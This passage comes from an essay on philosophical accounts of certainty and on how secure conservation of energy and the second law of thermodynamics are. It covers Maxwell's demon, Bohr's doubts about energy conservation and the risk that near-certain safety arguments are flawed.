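Olsson takes a more troubling example from one of Levi's own books. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, President Bush, Vice President Cheney and Defence Secretary Rumsfeld were presumably certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, so for them there was no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue.

Many people who had fully believed in the weapons later accepted that there were none. Their belief was corrigible, as Levi said beliefs should be, but the correction came after the invasion. Levi could reply that they should never have become certain on the evidence they had, and could add, as Olsson does, that they still had to justify the belief to the public and the United Nations. But once they were certain, they could expect an inspection only to confirm their belief or to mislead them. Someone with a credence of 0.95 would have seen a 1 in 20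 chance that the weapons did not exist, which is a good reason to let the inspectors finish.

A willingness to change one's mind does little good if certainty removes the reason to look for mistakes. This hardly matters for perpetual motion, because physicists and engineers keep testing conservation of energy in the course of other work, regardless of what a patent examiner believes. It matters much more for Landry's argument about AI, because few people have examined it closely and anyone who treated it as settled would lose a reason to check it.

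### Taking a law as settled for a purpose

Levi wanted people to apply the same standard of serious possibility in science and in practical life, but several other philosophers let the standard depend on the situation. In a 2013 paper, Roger Clarke argued that to believe something is to have a credence of 1 in it, but that people's credences depend on which possibilities they are taking seriously at the time. An engineer may give no credence to a failure of conservation of energy while designing a gearbox, but give it some an hour later in a seminar on the foundations of physics.

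On Clarke's view, she can truthfully say in the workshop, but not in the seminar, that she is 100% certain a perpetual motion machine is impossible. This gives Ellen's complaint about nitpicking some support. A critic who mentions that the laws might fail brings in a possibility that everyone had been ignoring, and Ellen may reasonably ask why anyone should stop ignoring it. But Landry was making a general claim about what people can know, and that seems more like the seminar than the workshop.

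Clarke has to explain where the engineer's credence comes from when she is in the seminar, since she can't get it by conditioning on anything she learned in the workshop. Keefe (2026), in *Belief, certainty and vagueness*, argues that Clarke's position is not viable. Keefe denies that belief is certainty and holds that "belief" is a vague term with borderline cases. On her view, the engineer could say "I believe that a perpetual motion machine is impossible" without being certain of it, and there is no exact credence at which belief begins.

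Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, concentrates on how people reason. Sully, a baseball fan, knows that the Boston Red Sox won the World Series in 2004. He can choose one of two free bets. The first pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year, and the second pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. He takes the second at once, because it pays more if the Red Sox win and the same if they don't. His anxious friend Mack wonders whether the year was really 2004, decides that it very probably was, and picks the same bet. Sully takes the 2004 result as given, while Mack assigns it a high probability.

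A patent examiner could treat conservation of energy as Sully treats the 2004 result. Suppose she can choose between $50 if an inventor's wheel is still running in a year and $60 if it is still running and has an ordinary source of power. If she takes the law as given, the wheel has an ordinary source in every case she considers where it is still running. She therefore chooses the second offer, which pays $10 more if the wheel is running and the same if it isn't. A colleague with a credence of 0.999999 in the law would make the same choice by comparing probabilities.

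Weatherson lets the examiner say that the law is settled for this choice, but he thinks people should go back to probabilities when a lot is at stake or the odds are long. In his example of misplaced stubbornness, a man called Stubbie takes the same maps and models for granted in every task, and even goes hiking with a street directory.

Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, likewise treats belief as a willingness to rely on a claim as a premise when deciding what to do. This willingness tends to fall as the stakes rise, and there may be few claims, if any, that a person would rely on no matter how high the stakes. He also separates belief from credence. Lottie, for example, holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. Her credence that it will lose is 0.9999, but she doesn't believe that it will lose. She relies only on the claim that it has a 0.9999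 chance of losing.

Both accounts raise a problem for Ellen's footnote, where he says that doubts about physical laws become a nitpick when humanity's survival is at stake. Weatherson and Williamson think that higher stakes make people less ready to take things for granted. Ellen could use his consistency argument in reply, since higher stakes would also make people less ready to take the safety of AI for granted. But that would be an argument for caution, which doesn't require certainty.

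Williamson's better-known and bolder claim, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows and nothing else. Any claim has probability 1 given itself, so whatever she knows has probability 1 on her evidence. A review of Jessica Brown's *Fallibilism* also associates him with the view that evidence must be true. On this view, if a physicist knows that energy is conserved, she may say flatly that a machine that creates energy is impossible, and the probability of this on her evidence is 1. If the law is false, she never knew it and the probability was never 1, though she might have been unable to tell.

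This probability can also be revised, because misleading evidence can destroy knowledge, and a claim she no longer knows is no longer part of her evidence. Williamson also denies that probability 1 amounts to certainty. His example is a fair coin tossed forever, which could land heads every time even though the probability of at least one tails is 1. On his view, Landry could say that conservation has probability 1 if people know that it holds, but this wouldn't help him persuade anyone who doubts that they know it.

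### "Certain" as loose speech

People often say things that are slightly false but close enough, such as "it's three o'clock" at two minutes past three. In "Full Belief and Loose Speech" (2019), Sarah Moss argued that talk about belief and certainty works in a similar way. Strictly speaking, certainty requires maximal confidence, but people may call themselves certain when falling short of that doesn't matter for their purposes. In her view, to believe something fully is roughly to be certain of it in this loose sense.

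On Moss's account, a speaker can say "I'm certain that a perpetual motion machine is impossible" with a credence of 0.999999, as long as nobody needs the exact figure. This fits Christiano's "forgivable exaggeration" well, since people usually forgive an exaggeration when its inaccuracy makes no difference.

But someone speaking loosely has to correct the statement when asked to be exact. If the friend is timing a rocket launch, the speaker should say that it is 3:02, not insist on three o'clock. When Christiano objected, Landry and Ellen defended the figure of 100%, so they can't have been speaking loosely.

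### Chances small enough to ignore

Long before these debates, mathematicians proposed rules for treating a very high probability as certainty. In *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), Jacob Bernoulli called something morally certain if its probability is so close to complete certainty that nobody can notice the difference. He suggested that magistrates set a threshold, perhaps 99/100 or 999/1000, so that judges would know when they had enough proof.

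Bernoulli also calculated how much evidence could meet such a standard. Suppose an urn contains three white pebbles for every two black ones, and someone draws pebbles one at a time, putting each back. He showed that 25,550 draws are enough to make the odds more than 1,000 to 1 that between 58% and 62% of the pebbles drawn will be white. A physicist with a credence of 0.999999 in conservation of energy could say she is morally certain no machine will violate it, and anyone could check her statement against the agreed limit.

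In 1843, Antoine Augustin Cournot observed that a cone can mathematically balance on its tip, but that the chance of placing it exactly right is infinitely small. He called such events physically impossible. Later writers gave the name Cournot's principle to the rule that an event with a very small probability, picked out in advance, will not happen. The event must be picked out in advance because any particular sequence of 100 coin flips has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, yet one such sequence occurs whenever somebody flips a coin 100 times.

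Émile Borel, who called this principle the only law of chance, set numerical thresholds for it. He considered a probability of one in a million negligible on the human scale. A Parisian's risk of dying in a traffic accident on a given day was about that large, and people still left their homes. Across the whole population of the Earth, events this unlikely happen all the time, so Borel set smaller thresholds for larger scales.

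Those limits apply to the second law of thermodynamics, which allows exceptions with tiny probabilities. The last column of the table gives the smallest number of gas molecules, moving independently in a box, for which the chance of finding them all in the left half is below Borel's limit.

| Scale | Negligible below | Molecules needed |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10⁻⁶ | 20 |
| Terrestrial | 10⁻¹⁵ | 50 |
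| Cosmic | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 167 |

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules. If an inventor's engine needs all of them to gather on one side by chance, then on Borel's view a physicist can simply say that it won't happen. She can still agree that the probability is above 0, because she is making a prediction without claiming a credence of 1.

A machine of the first kind is different because standard physics rules it out altogether. The remaining doubt is whether standard physics is right, and nobody can calculate the probability of that by counting molecules or pebbles. To use Borel's limits, the physicist would first have to estimate the probability that the law fails in a way an inventor could exploit. She might defend a figure below one in a million. To defend a figure below 10⁻⁵⁰, starting from even odds, she would need about 166 independent test results that each doubled the odds against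 such a failure.

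## How secure conservation of energy and the second law are

Physicists have already corrected both laws. An expanding universe generally has no total energy that stays constant, and experimenters have observed entropy falling in a small volume of water. Neither correction has helped anyone build a perpetual motion machine, and Landry and Christiano were arguing about people who try to build them. A person can doubt that either law holds exactly and everywhere, and still be nearly certain that it holds closely enough, wherever engineers can work, to rule out such machines.

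### Where conservation of energy comes from

A single particle is enough to show how Noether's theorem gets conservation of energy from laws that do not change with time. Suppose the particle has mass *m* and moves along a line at speed *v*, and its potential energy *V* depends on its position *x* and perhaps also on the time *t*. Its total energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + *V*(*x*, *t*)

and the rate at which this changes is

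d*E*/d*t* = *mv* × d*v*/d*t* + *v* × ∂*V*/∂*x* + ∂*V*/∂*t*

The terms come, in order, from the particle changing speed, from its moving to a place where *V* is different, and from *V* changing at a fixed place. By Newton's second law, *m* × d*v*/d*t* equals the force, which is −∂*V*/∂*x*. The first two terms therefore cancel and leave

d*E*/d*t* = ∂*V*/∂*t*

So energy stays constant if *V* does not depend on the date, and it can change if *V* does, as in the world where gravity was weaker on Mondays. Noether proved that energy also stays constant in every theory whose equations of motion come from a single function, called a Lagrangian, if that function does not explicitly depend on time.

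The theorem is mathematics, so Ellen can fairly call it certain, but conservation of energy is only about as secure as the claim that the world has a Lagrangian of this kind. That claim can easily be false for part of the world. Aoki (2025) points out in *Is energy conserved in general relativity?* that a system's own energy need not be conserved when the system is in an outside electric field that changes with time.

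Physicists can test whether the laws change over time. If the strength of electromagnetism were drifting, the relative rates of different kinds of atomic clock would slowly change. Physicists at Germany's national metrology institute compared such clocks over several years and reported in 2021 that any drift is at most a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. If the force grew by one part in 10¹⁸ a year, an inventor could gain energy by pulling opposite charges apart in January and letting them come together in December. Even if she stored the whole yearly output of a one-gigawatt power station this way, she would gain only about 0.03 joules.

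Other tests look for energy appearing or vanishing. *Probing Poincaré Violation* (2022) considers theories in which the laws of electromagnetism oscillate. Particles could then gain or lose energy in fixed amounts, and pairs of photons or electrons could appear out of empty space. The paper uses these processes to set limits on how strong the oscillations can be. *Energy nonconservation and relativistic trajectories* (Bonder, Herrera and Rubiol, 2022) calculates how a small body would accelerate if it lost energy, and uses observations of the Solar System to set a limit on how much energy it could lose.

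### Energy in an expanding universe

In general relativity, the geometry of space can change with time, and Noether's condition then fails. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) explains that light loses energy as the universe expands, because the expansion stretches its wavelength (astronomers call this redshift) and a photon with a longer wavelength has less energy. If distances have doubled since a galaxy emitted its light, each photon arrives with half its original energy. The wavelength of the oldest light that telescopes can detect has stretched by a factor of about 1,090, so each photon arrives with less than a thousandth of its original energy.

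Davis considers a box that grows with the universe to rule out the possibility that something else gains the energy that light loses. The universe is much the same everywhere on large scales, so no box can keep gaining energy from neighbouring boxes. When distances double, the energy of ordinary matter in the box stays the same and the energy of light halves. The energy of a cosmological constant, the simplest candidate for the dark energy that speeds up the expansion, grows eightfold. The total therefore cannot stay constant. Energy is still conserved at every point and in every interaction, so conservation applies to a wheel in a laboratory, which is a collection of such interactions.

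Physicists agree on what telescopes show but describe it differently. Davis argues that the photon has lost no energy, because the observers who measure its energy are moving away from its source. Sean Carroll's *Energy Is Not Conserved* (2010) says that the photon does lose energy, and that the amounts of light elements made in the first three minutes after the Big Bang confirm this, because they depend on how fast the energy of radiation was falling. Schmekel's *Energy Conservation and Cosmological Redshift from the Brown-York Quasi-Local Energy* (2020) defines a region's energy by what happens at its boundary, and argues that redshift need not violate conservation of energy.

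Many textbooks try to restore a conserved total by including the energy of gravity. On that view, two stars circling each other spiral inwards because gravitational waves carry off their energy. Aoki thinks their energy simply decreases. General relativity allows physicists to label times and places however they like, and by a second theorem of Noether's, the quantity derived from this freedom stays constant whether or not Einstein's equations hold. We therefore can't learn anything about how stars move from the fact that it is constant. Poincaré's reduced version of energy conservation, "there is something which remains constant", was certain for much the same reason and equally uninformative.

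If Aoki is right, conservation of energy does not rule out a star forming from empty curved space, though he argues that a different conserved quantity makes this unlikely. The amounts of energy within an inventor's reach are far too small to be useful. Light that travels between galaxies for a year loses about one part in 14 billion of its energy, and she needs a gain. Dark energy does offer a gain, but a cubic kilometre of space contains only about 0.6 joules of it, and would acquire roughly another 10⁻¹⁰ joules a year if it expanded with the universe. Laboratories, planets and galaxies don't expand in this way, and nobody knows how to extract dark energy. Davis's earlier Scientific American article, *Is the Universe Leaking Energy?*, calls perpetual motion machines a mirage, and the magazine's editors add that phenomena inside the galaxy generally conserve energy.

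### The physicists who doubted the law

Landry thinks that anyone who doubts conservation of energy gives up the means of knowing anything, but Niels Bohr, one of the founders of quantum theory, doubted the law twice and continued to do physics.

Niels Bohr's first attempt to give up strict conservation of energy was a theory he proposed with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater in 1924. Arthur Compton had found that X-rays have a longer wavelength after scattering from electrons, as if each X-ray photon had hit an electron and given it some energy. But he had measured only the X-rays, so he could not tell whether an electron recoiled every time. Bohr did not believe in photons. In the 1924 theory, energy and momentum balanced on average over many events but not in each one, so an electron could recoil without X-rays scattering at the same moment.

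Bonolis (2011), in *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi*, describes how Bothe and Hans Geiger tested the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater. They put two counters side by side and sent X-rays through one, which registered recoiling electrons while the other registered scattered quanta. They recorded the signals on fast photographic film and looked for pairs within a thousandth of a second of each other. They estimated that, if the theory were right, the chance of as many coincidences as they found was 1 in 400,000. Soon afterwards, Compton and Alfred Simon photographed the particles' tracks in a cloud chamber and found that energy and momentum were conserved in the scattering.

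If Compton's account made that many coincidences likely, the film supplied about 56 decibels of evidence on Jaynes's scale. A physicist who started at 1,000 to 1 in favour of Bohr would have ended at about 400 to 1 against him.

Bohr's next doubts concerned beta decay, in which a nucleus emits an electron. Every nucleus of a given kind should lose the same energy, and physicists believed that only the electron came out, so every electron should have carried off the same amount. But electrons from radium E, a form of bismuth, had energies anywhere up to 1.05 million electronvolts (a unit suited to single particles), with an average of about 390,000.

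The electrons might all have started with the full amount of energy and lost some of it on the way out. Franklin's *The Prehistory of the Neutrino* recounts that Charles Ellis and William Wooster realised the lost energy would then appear as heat. In 1927 they measured the heat and found 344,000 electronvolts per decay, give or take 40,000. This matched the average energy of the electrons and was far below the maximum, so about two thirds of the expected energy was missing. Lise Meitner, who had doubted their view, repeated the measurement with Wilhelm Orthmann and got 337,000. She wrote to Ellis that he was right and that she did not understand the result at all.

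Bohr was willing to conclude that energy is conserved only on average in beta decay. He also suggested that stars might shine by violating the law. According to *Before Bethe* (2022), he first discussed this in 1929, and Lev Landau called it "a beautiful idea" in a 1932 paper. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli proposed what he called a desperate remedy, that an unseen neutral particle, later named the neutrino, might leave with the electron and carry the missing energy. Pauli explained why he kept the law in a letter to Oskar Klein that month, which appears in the proceedings *Neutrino Astrophysics*. He could see no reason why electric charge should be conserved in beta decay if energy was not, and he thought that something very strange would also have to happen to weight. He admitted that these reasons were not absolutely compelling.

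By 1933 Pauli had a better argument, which Brown reprints in *The idea of the neutrino*. If energy were conserved only on average, some electrons should leave with more energy than the nucleus had lost, to balance those that left with less. But the electrons' energies had an upper limit, and Ellis and Nevill Mott had proposed that this limit equalled the difference in energy between the old nucleus and the new one. Without a neutrino, beta decay would therefore lose energy and never gain it, so energy would not be conserved even on average.

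Enrico Fermi soon built a successful theory of beta decay around the neutrino, and Bohr withdrew his doubts in 1936. That same year, Paul Dirac proposed a theory in which energy was conserved only statistically (*Visions of Revolutions*, 2011), although he had earlier told Bohr that he preferred "to keep rigorous conservation of energy at all costs" (*Diagnosing Disagreements*, 2019). Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected neutrinos in 1956. *Symmetries and their breaking in the fundamental laws of physics* (2020) recounts the history up to that point.

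The law survived each time, as Landry could reply, and that is a good reason to trust it more. But physicists learned this from experiments that could have gone the other way, and Bohr did not need to believe in strict conservation to read a calorimeter or accept Fermi's theory. Dirac's change of mind also shows that a physicist's commitment to a law "at all costs" may last only a few years and need not reflect what anybody knows.

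The neutrino did more than account for the missing energy, so Pauli's remedy differs from the similar-looking move that Poincaré described, in which physicists save the law by inventing a new form of energy. The neutrino also explained the upper limit on the electrons' energy, and experimenters could look for it in places where no energy seemed to be missing. If they had searched for a century and found nothing, physicists might well have returned to Bohr's view.

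### Energy in a quantum measurement

Quantum mechanics gives another reason to doubt conservation of energy, and physicists were still arguing about it in late 2026. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states with different energies, and then it has no definite energy. Suppose it is in an equal combination of a state with 1 unit of energy and a state with 3. Its average energy is 2 units, which stays the same until someone measures it. The measurement gives either 1 or 3, so the average falls or rises by one unit.

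*Energy Non-conservation in Quantum Mechanics* (Carroll and Lodman, 2021) argues that when a quantum measurement changes a system's energy, the measuring device need not supply or absorb the difference, although most people would guess that it does. The paper also argues that the change can be arbitrarily large, however the measurement takes place. In the many-worlds interpretation, the possible results occur in separate branches of the universe. The total energy over all branches stays constant, but people in any one branch can still see the energy in their branch change.

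*Energy Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics* proposed an experiment with two spinning particles. *Comment on "Energy Non-Conservation in Quantum Mechanics"* (2022) replies that, when the experiment is analyzed correctly, conservation holds for every possible outcome. Earlier, *On the Status of Conservation Laws in Physics* (Maudlin, Okon and Sudarsky, 2019) had found that if measuring devices do compensate for apparent violations of conservation, they seem able to do so only non-locally, through some connection across a distance.

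Aharonov, Popescu and Rohrlich (2024), in *Conservation laws and the foundations of quantum mechanics*, look instead at how the particle got into its superposition. Another system had to prepare the particle, and the two remain slightly correlated. If the particle has one unit more of the conserved quantity than average, the preparer has one unit less. They conjecture that a full analysis of any experiment will show conservation in each individual case. In 2025, Daniel Collins and Sandu Popescu worked out the idea for angular momentum, a measure of rotation, and suggested that energy would behave similarly.

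*Conservation in Every Quantum Measurement Outcome?* (Okon, Sudarsky and Wiedemann, 2026) gives two good reasons to doubt this conjecture. First, the preparer must itself be in a superposition, so it has no definite energy before or after the measurement, and no definite amount can have passed from it to the particle. Only the probabilities balance, which is the statistical conservation that everyone already accepted. Second, for energy in particular, the preparer and the particle must interact, and their interaction has an energy that belongs to neither of them alone, so adding up their separate energies is not enough. These objections leave the conjecture unproved, but they don't show that it is false.

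*A Causal Schrödinger-Newton Theory that Conserves Energy and Momentum* (2026) treats it as settled that standard quantum mechanics doesn't require conservation during a measurement. According to the paper, this is not inconsistent, because standard quantum mechanics doesn't predict which result an observer will get.

Even if Carroll and Lodman are right, an inventor cannot expect to profit, because the total energy, including the device's, is still conserved on average over all outcomes. Suppose she repeats the measurement 10,000 times, gaining or losing one unit of energy each time with equal probability. She will typically end up about 100 units ahead or behind. Keeping only the runs that gain energy doesn't help, because she also had to supply energy for the runs that lost it.

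### Why the second law is statistical

The entropy of a system in a given condition is

*S* = *k* × ln *W*

where *W* is the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, ln is the natural logarithm, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The 100 gas molecules from the earlier example have 2¹⁰⁰ times fewer arrangements when they are all in the left half of the box, so their entropy is then lower by *k* × ln 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹ joules per kelvin. If they reshuffled a billion times a second, an observer would have to wait about 40 trillion years, on average, to see it happen.

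More generally, the chance of finding an isolated system's entropy Δ*S* below its usual level is roughly exp(−Δ*S*/*k*). For a drop of one billionth of a joule per kelvin, Δ*S*/*k* is about 7 × 10¹³, so the chance is about exp(−7 × 10¹³), a decimal with about 31 trillion zeros after the point.

A billionth of a joule per kelvin is a very small decrease in entropy. A perpetual-motion machine of the second kind would cause it by drawing 3 × 10⁻⁷ joules of heat from a room at 300 kelvin and turning all of it into work, which is enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by 3 centimetres. A useful machine would have to do far more, and do it repeatedly.

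The second law is only statistical because the motions of molecules are reversible. If a gas spreads out from a corner, a film of it run backwards shows the molecules gathering in the corner, and every collision in the film obeys the laws of mechanics. Wolfram's *Computational Foundations for the Second Law of Thermodynamics* illustrates this with simple computer models whose rules work equally well in both directions. An orderly block of cells becomes disordered whether the computer runs the model forwards or backwards. Some disordered patterns must therefore lead to order, but setting one up would require choosing every cell correctly.

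Wolfram remarks that physicists have often seemed close to proving the second law but have always needed an extra assumption. He argues that the law holds for us because we lack the computing power to find the special starting states from which entropy would decrease. He allows that the law might look different to other observers, or even to us with future technology. On this account, the law depends partly on what observers can do, which seems to leave open the possibility that an inventor with a powerful enough computer could get around it.

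Strictly speaking, physics does not rule out a perpetual motion machine of the second kind working briefly. Loew points out in *Boltzmannian Immortality* that if the universe lasts forever, random fluctuations will almost certainly produce pianos and whole galaxies eventually. But if each cycle of the machine independently needs a lucky fluctuation with probability *p* less than 1, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ, which tends to 0 as *n* grows, so the machine would almost certainly not run forever.

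### Small violations and Maxwell's demon

Since the 1990s, physicists have had an exact rule for how often entropy falls, called the fluctuation theorem. In its simplest form, it compares the chance that a process produces an amount of entropy *A* with the chance that it uses up the same amount:

P(+*A*) ÷ P(−*A*) = exp(*A*/*k*)

A rise is only 2.7 times as likely as a fall if *A* equals *k*, but about 22,000 times as likely if *A* is 10*k*. For the grain of sand, the ratio is exp(7 × 10¹³).

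In 2002 Wang and colleagues tested the theorem on a latex bead about six thousandths of a millimetre across. They held it in water with a focused laser beam and moved the beam relative to the water. Usually the beam did work to drag the bead along, and this work became heat. But sometimes the water molecules happened to push the bead the right way, so heat from the water did some of the work. The team followed the bead hundreds of times and calculated the entropy produced each time. Over short periods, entropy fell in many of these runs, and in some it was still lower after about two seconds. Such runs became rarer the longer the team watched, as the theorem predicts, and on average entropy always increased.

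An inventor might hope to catch the lucky pushes and avoid the others. In 1867, James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that does this, now called Maxwell's demon. It guards a small door between two boxes of gas at the same temperature, letting only fast molecules through in one direction and only slow ones in the other. One box heats up while the other cools, and an engine can run on the temperature difference. The demon seems to break the second law without doing any work on the gas.

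Leo Szilard simplified the story in 1929 by using a single molecule. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, notes which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition into the empty half. The molecule takes heat from its surroundings and turns it into at most *kT* × ln 2 of work each time, where *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

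But the demon has now stored one bit, which records whether the molecule was on the left or the right. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least *kT* × ln 2 of heat into the surroundings. Charles Bennett later used this to explain why the demon fails. It may be able to observe molecules without using energy, but it must erase its memory when that fills up, which takes at least as much work as it has gained. To lift the grain of sand, it would need about 10¹⁴ bits, or 13 terabytes, of blank memory. Wolfram's future technology would face the same problem if it had to collect and store data about molecules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues erased a one-bit memory made from a trapped bead, and found that the heat released approached Landauer's limit when they worked slowly.

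The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected in the late 1990s that people usually justify Landauer's principle by assuming the second law, so they cannot use it to defend that law against demons. This objection is fair to some versions of the defense. Yudkowsky's argument from Liouville's theorem does better because it starts from mechanics. It implies that a demon can reduce the uncertainty about a gas only by moving that uncertainty somewhere else, such as into its own memory.

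### Records and the past

The evidence for the second law raises a similar but stranger problem. *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law* (Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst, 2025) begins with the well-known puzzle of the Boltzmann brain, a brain that forms by random fluctuation, complete with memories of a past that never happened. Such a fluctuation is extremely unlikely at any given moment. But suppose a physicist assumes only reversible mechanics and the world's present low-entropy state. Entropy will then very probably be higher in the future, and by the same calculation it was very probably higher in the past. Her memories and laboratory notebooks would most likely have formed by chance.

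The answer she will want to give, that entropy was lower yesterday because of the second law, is circular. She knows the second law from records of past experiments, and her trust in records depends on the second law. For example, a footprint on a beach is evidence of a walker only if the sand was smooth beforehand and does not arrange itself into footprints.

Wolpert and colleagues argue that if she assumes her records are reliable, the records support the laws of physics, and she is very unlikely to be a Boltzmann brain. If she doesn't assume this, she has no evidence for the laws of mechanics, and so no argument that she is a Boltzmann brain. Either way, the original argument gives her no reason to believe that she is one. But they warn that a circular argument can still have a true conclusion, and they take no position on whether the second law or the Boltzmann brain hypothesis is correct.

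They then treat entropy as a quantity that changes randomly, under a rule that is the same in both directions of time. To calculate its history, one has to choose when to fix its value. Fixing only a low value in the distant past gives the second law, while fixing only the present value gives Boltzmann brains. They also discuss an intermediate version involving the year 1000 CE. The rule doesn't determine which moment to choose, so in this respect they call the second law and the Boltzmann brain hypothesis "equally legitimate (or not)".

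This is the closest physics comes to Landry's argument that people cannot doubt a law and keep their grounds for knowledge. Someone who denies that entropy was lower in the past can no longer rely on the records she might cite to support her denial. But to trust those records, she needs only a general claim about the past, not an exceptionless law about every future machine. If an engine broke the second law in a laboratory next year, the footprints on the beach would still be as good evidence as before. Having to assume something also doesn't make it certain. A Bayesian can include the reliability of records in her starting credences, just as Wrinch and Jeffreys gave a law a positive probability before any evidence.

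### Which failures would help an inventor

A failure of conservation would be useful only if it produced an energy gain that somebody could control and repeat, and that exceeded the energy needed to run the machine. None of the exceptions above comes close, and neither do more speculative ideas. Nautilus' *Is the Law of Conservation of Energy Cancelled?* describes a proposal that dark energy is the accumulated effect of every local violation of conservation in the history of the universe. If that were correct, the law would be false, but the violations would be so small that they would be noticeable only when added up across the cosmos. The debates of 2025 and 2026 about gravity and quantum measurement are also about what energy is and when physicists can define it. Papers by Aoki and by Okon and colleagues challenge common ways of defending the law, but neither describes a way to get work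 from nothing.

Still, small corrections are sometimes useful. Nuclear reactors run on the small failure of conservation of mass when uranium splits. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a gram of radium gives off about 100 calories of heat an hour with no visible change. A sceptical examiner of the time, shown an engine that ran on this heat, might have looked for a hidden battery. She would have been right that the engine had an energy source, but no physicist in 1890 could have told her that it was the slow decay of radium, half of which is gone after 1,600 years. Bohr's puzzle about the stars had a similar answer, because they run on nuclear fusion.

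The claim that no machine does work without a source of energy is much more secure than the claim that physicists already know every source. An inventor who announces a perpetual motion machine might conceivably have found a new fuel, though fraud or error is far more likely. Finding a new fuel wouldn't show that perpetual motion is possible. But the possibility suggests caution about what the ban on perpetual motion covers, because the ban leaves open how much energy people might one day get from sources they don't yet understand.

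The probability exp(−7 × 10¹³) holds only if statistical mechanics is correct and the machine has no hidden source of energy. Nobody has evidence that could make the chance of a mistake in physics nearly that small, especially since experts have sometimes been wrong when they felt sure. A credence of one in a billion that the ban will fail would already be very low, and almost all of it would come from doubt about the theory.

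## How often near-certain arguments turn out wrong

A calculated chance of exp(−7 × 10¹³), or a proof that the chance is exactly zero, can be trusted only as much as the argument behind it. To turn either into a credence, people need a rough idea of how often arguments that look this good are wrong.

### Doubt about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include this kind of doubt. Their formula has the same form as the one for Ellen's proof about the wheel, but in place of "the premises are true" it has the wider claim *A*, that the whole argument is sound. If *X* is an event, such as a catastrophe, then

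P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A report that calculates a risk supplies only P(*X* | *A*), and its readers have to estimate the rest. Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, its argument has only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The case where the argument holds adds about one in a billion to the risk, and the case where it fails adds one in a million. The total risk is therefore just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. It would hardly change if the report's figure were one in a trillion.

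Some reports conclude that an event is impossible, which sets P(*X* | *A*) to 0 but doesn't change the second product, so P(*X*) can still be above 0. Christiano could have given Landry this reply without any view about laws of nature, because it holds even if only the author's algebra is in doubt.

One in a thousand may be too low an error rate for an ordinary paper. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research, where journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the retraction rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, though physics may do better than medicine.

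Doubt about an argument that puts a risk at one in a billion is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost every other possible value is higher. By the same reasoning, doubt lowers a probability very close to 1. The paper also considers whether its own argument is flawed. If there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value after all, the risk in the example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is still about one in ten million.

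The argument against perpetual motion machines is much shorter than a typical paper, and people have checked it for more than 150 years. Someone might put the chance of a flaw at one in a million, and the chance that an inventor could exploit the flaw at one in a thousand. Multiplying these gives a one in a billion chance that an inventor could build a working machine, though both numbers are guesses.

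### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. A theory, such as Newtonian mechanics, is too general to apply directly. A model applies it to a particular case, for instance an asteroid with a certain mass and speed, and a calculation then gets a number out of the model. If *T*, *M* and *C* mean that each of these is good enough for the purpose,

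P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*)

Their example of a theory failing is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how fast it loses heat. The real figure is about 4.5 billion. Kelvin could not have known about radioactive decay, which heats the rocks. But the main mistake may have been in his model rather than in the theory behind it. In 1895 John Perry, his former assistant, pointed out that the Earth could be far older if heat moved through its interior more easily than Kelvin assumed. Geophysicists now think that this mattered more than radioactivity. If so, Kelvin could have corrected his model with the physics he had.

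The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a bad model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The standard example of a calculation error is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

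Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 drug doses in 100 wrong. The paper suggests that a one in a thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation is not unreasonable for people who estimate risks. It also cites audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in real use. (Yudkowsky's acquaintance with the thrust machine had relied on a spreadsheet.)

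### Particle colliders

The paper's main test case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, New York, some people worried it might create a clump of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the chance of this below 2 in a billion per year of operation. It drew on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars.

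That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk calculated in the analysis.

This argument had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noted that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if such collisions had destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be living on one that survived. They corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and found that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held up despite the gap, which shows that a flaw in a safety argument doesn't by itself make a disaster likely.

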